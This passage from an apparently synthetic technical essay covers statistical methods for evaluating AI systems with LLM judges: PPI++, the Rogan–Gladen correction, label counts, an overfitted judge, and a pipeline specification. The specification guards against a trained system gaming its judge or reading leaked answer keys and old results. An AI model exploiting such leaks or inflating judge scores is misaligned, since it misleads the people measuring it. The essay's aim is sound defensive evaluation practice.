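With a good judge, PPI++ makes 200 labels as useful as about 1,050. With Zhou's judge, it adds almost nothing before or after training, but it does no harm. The Rogan–Gladen formula does worse in both rows than ignoring the judge. If a judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often and half the answers are right, the formula beats plain labels only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time.

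Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels too. Before training, Zhou's judge overstated the pass rate by 50.7 points. Subtracting that from the later pass rate of 93.8% gives 43%, which is better than 92% but still double the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula partly because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled answers differ from the ones under evaluation. This is a fair objection to reusing old labels, but it doesn't apply if people label a random sample of the current answers.

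Fiedler's biology test was a harder case even with fresh labels. With the Mistral judge, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. With the other judge, the estimate was 13.7. An unlucky labelled sample could have pushed both estimates in the same direction, since the method is unbiased only on average over many samples.

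Newer versions are designed to get more from each label. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes the software library GLIDE, lists several. One chooses a separate λ for each type of question. Another has people label more of the answers the judge is uncertain about and accounts for the uneven sampling. A third combines several judges, each with its own λ, which is safer than taking a vote among them because the human labels reveal a mistake that all the judges share. Others account for the cost of each label or replace the usual approximation when the sample is small. Chen and colleagues' own method learns the relation between the judge's score and the human label. For simple right-or-wrong labels, it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

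The GLIDE paper also warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A team that keeps labelling until the result looks good is selecting lucky results again.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the method. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. The judge in that example passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy were 50%, an interval of the same width would take about 640 labels using this judge with the Rogan–Gladen formula, 240 using it with PPI++, and 380 without any judge.

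### A judge tuned on 15 examples

A small labelled set can overstate a judge's accuracy when the developer also uses it to improve the judge. Wahi reports on a judge that rated the code in software directories. After tuning on 15 directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories used for tuning. A language model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of theirs on average, supplied the reference scores for the other 39, so the 51.9% match rate doesn't measure agreement with people. If the same instructions gave the same scores both times, the judge matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The tuning may have fitted those 15 examples and not human judgment in general, but the drop could also come partly from errors in the model's reference scores.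 Wahi acknowledges that using a model's scores as the reference is an example of the practice the paper criticises.

Even without any tuning, chance makes a score of 12 out of 15 imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 55% to 93% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations with 15 items that Wilson intervals contained the true pass rate 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the popular bootstrap, which resamples the data.

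Held-out cases are the right safeguard, but there have to be enough of them. On Wahi's largest set, an optimised system improved by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, so the result is compatible with anything from no gain to a much larger one, although Wahi considers the match between the two gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

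### A specification

No one has tested the following pipeline as a whole. Its numbers come from the calculations above.

1. Before training starts, freeze at least three opponents from different developers, about 400 points apart, together with their search settings and openings. When the system scores above 90% against the strongest, add a stronger one and play it against the old ones before retiring any. For written answers, freeze the questions, the judge's version and its instructions, and carry at least a fifth of the questions over whenever the set changes.

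2. Keep the answer key, the held-out questions and the anchors' games out of training, and out of every decision about which version to keep. Remove old results from any computer the system can read. Return only a total score to the people or programs that tune the system, and include one or two impossible cases.

3. Have people label a random sample of the current system's answers without knowing who wrote them. About 400 usable labels give a margin of 5 percentage points with no help from a judge. Order half as many pairs again if two readers must agree, and fix the number beforehand. To measure F within 10 points, the sample needs about 100 wrong answers.

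4. Measure T and F again, on new answers, after every round of training or selection that used the judge, and whenever the judge or its instructions change. Do it early if the internal score rises and the anchored score doesn't. If T − F falls below about 0.7, stop using the Rogan–Gladen formula and rely on PPI++ or on the labels alone.

5. Publish the internal and anchored scores side by side, with the full table of results between players. Fiedler recommends reporting T, F and their difference for each model, with confidence intervals and the source of the uncertainty. Add the number of labels, how often the labellers agreed, how many versions the developer tried, which families the judges and contestants belong to, and whether any anchor ever influenced training.
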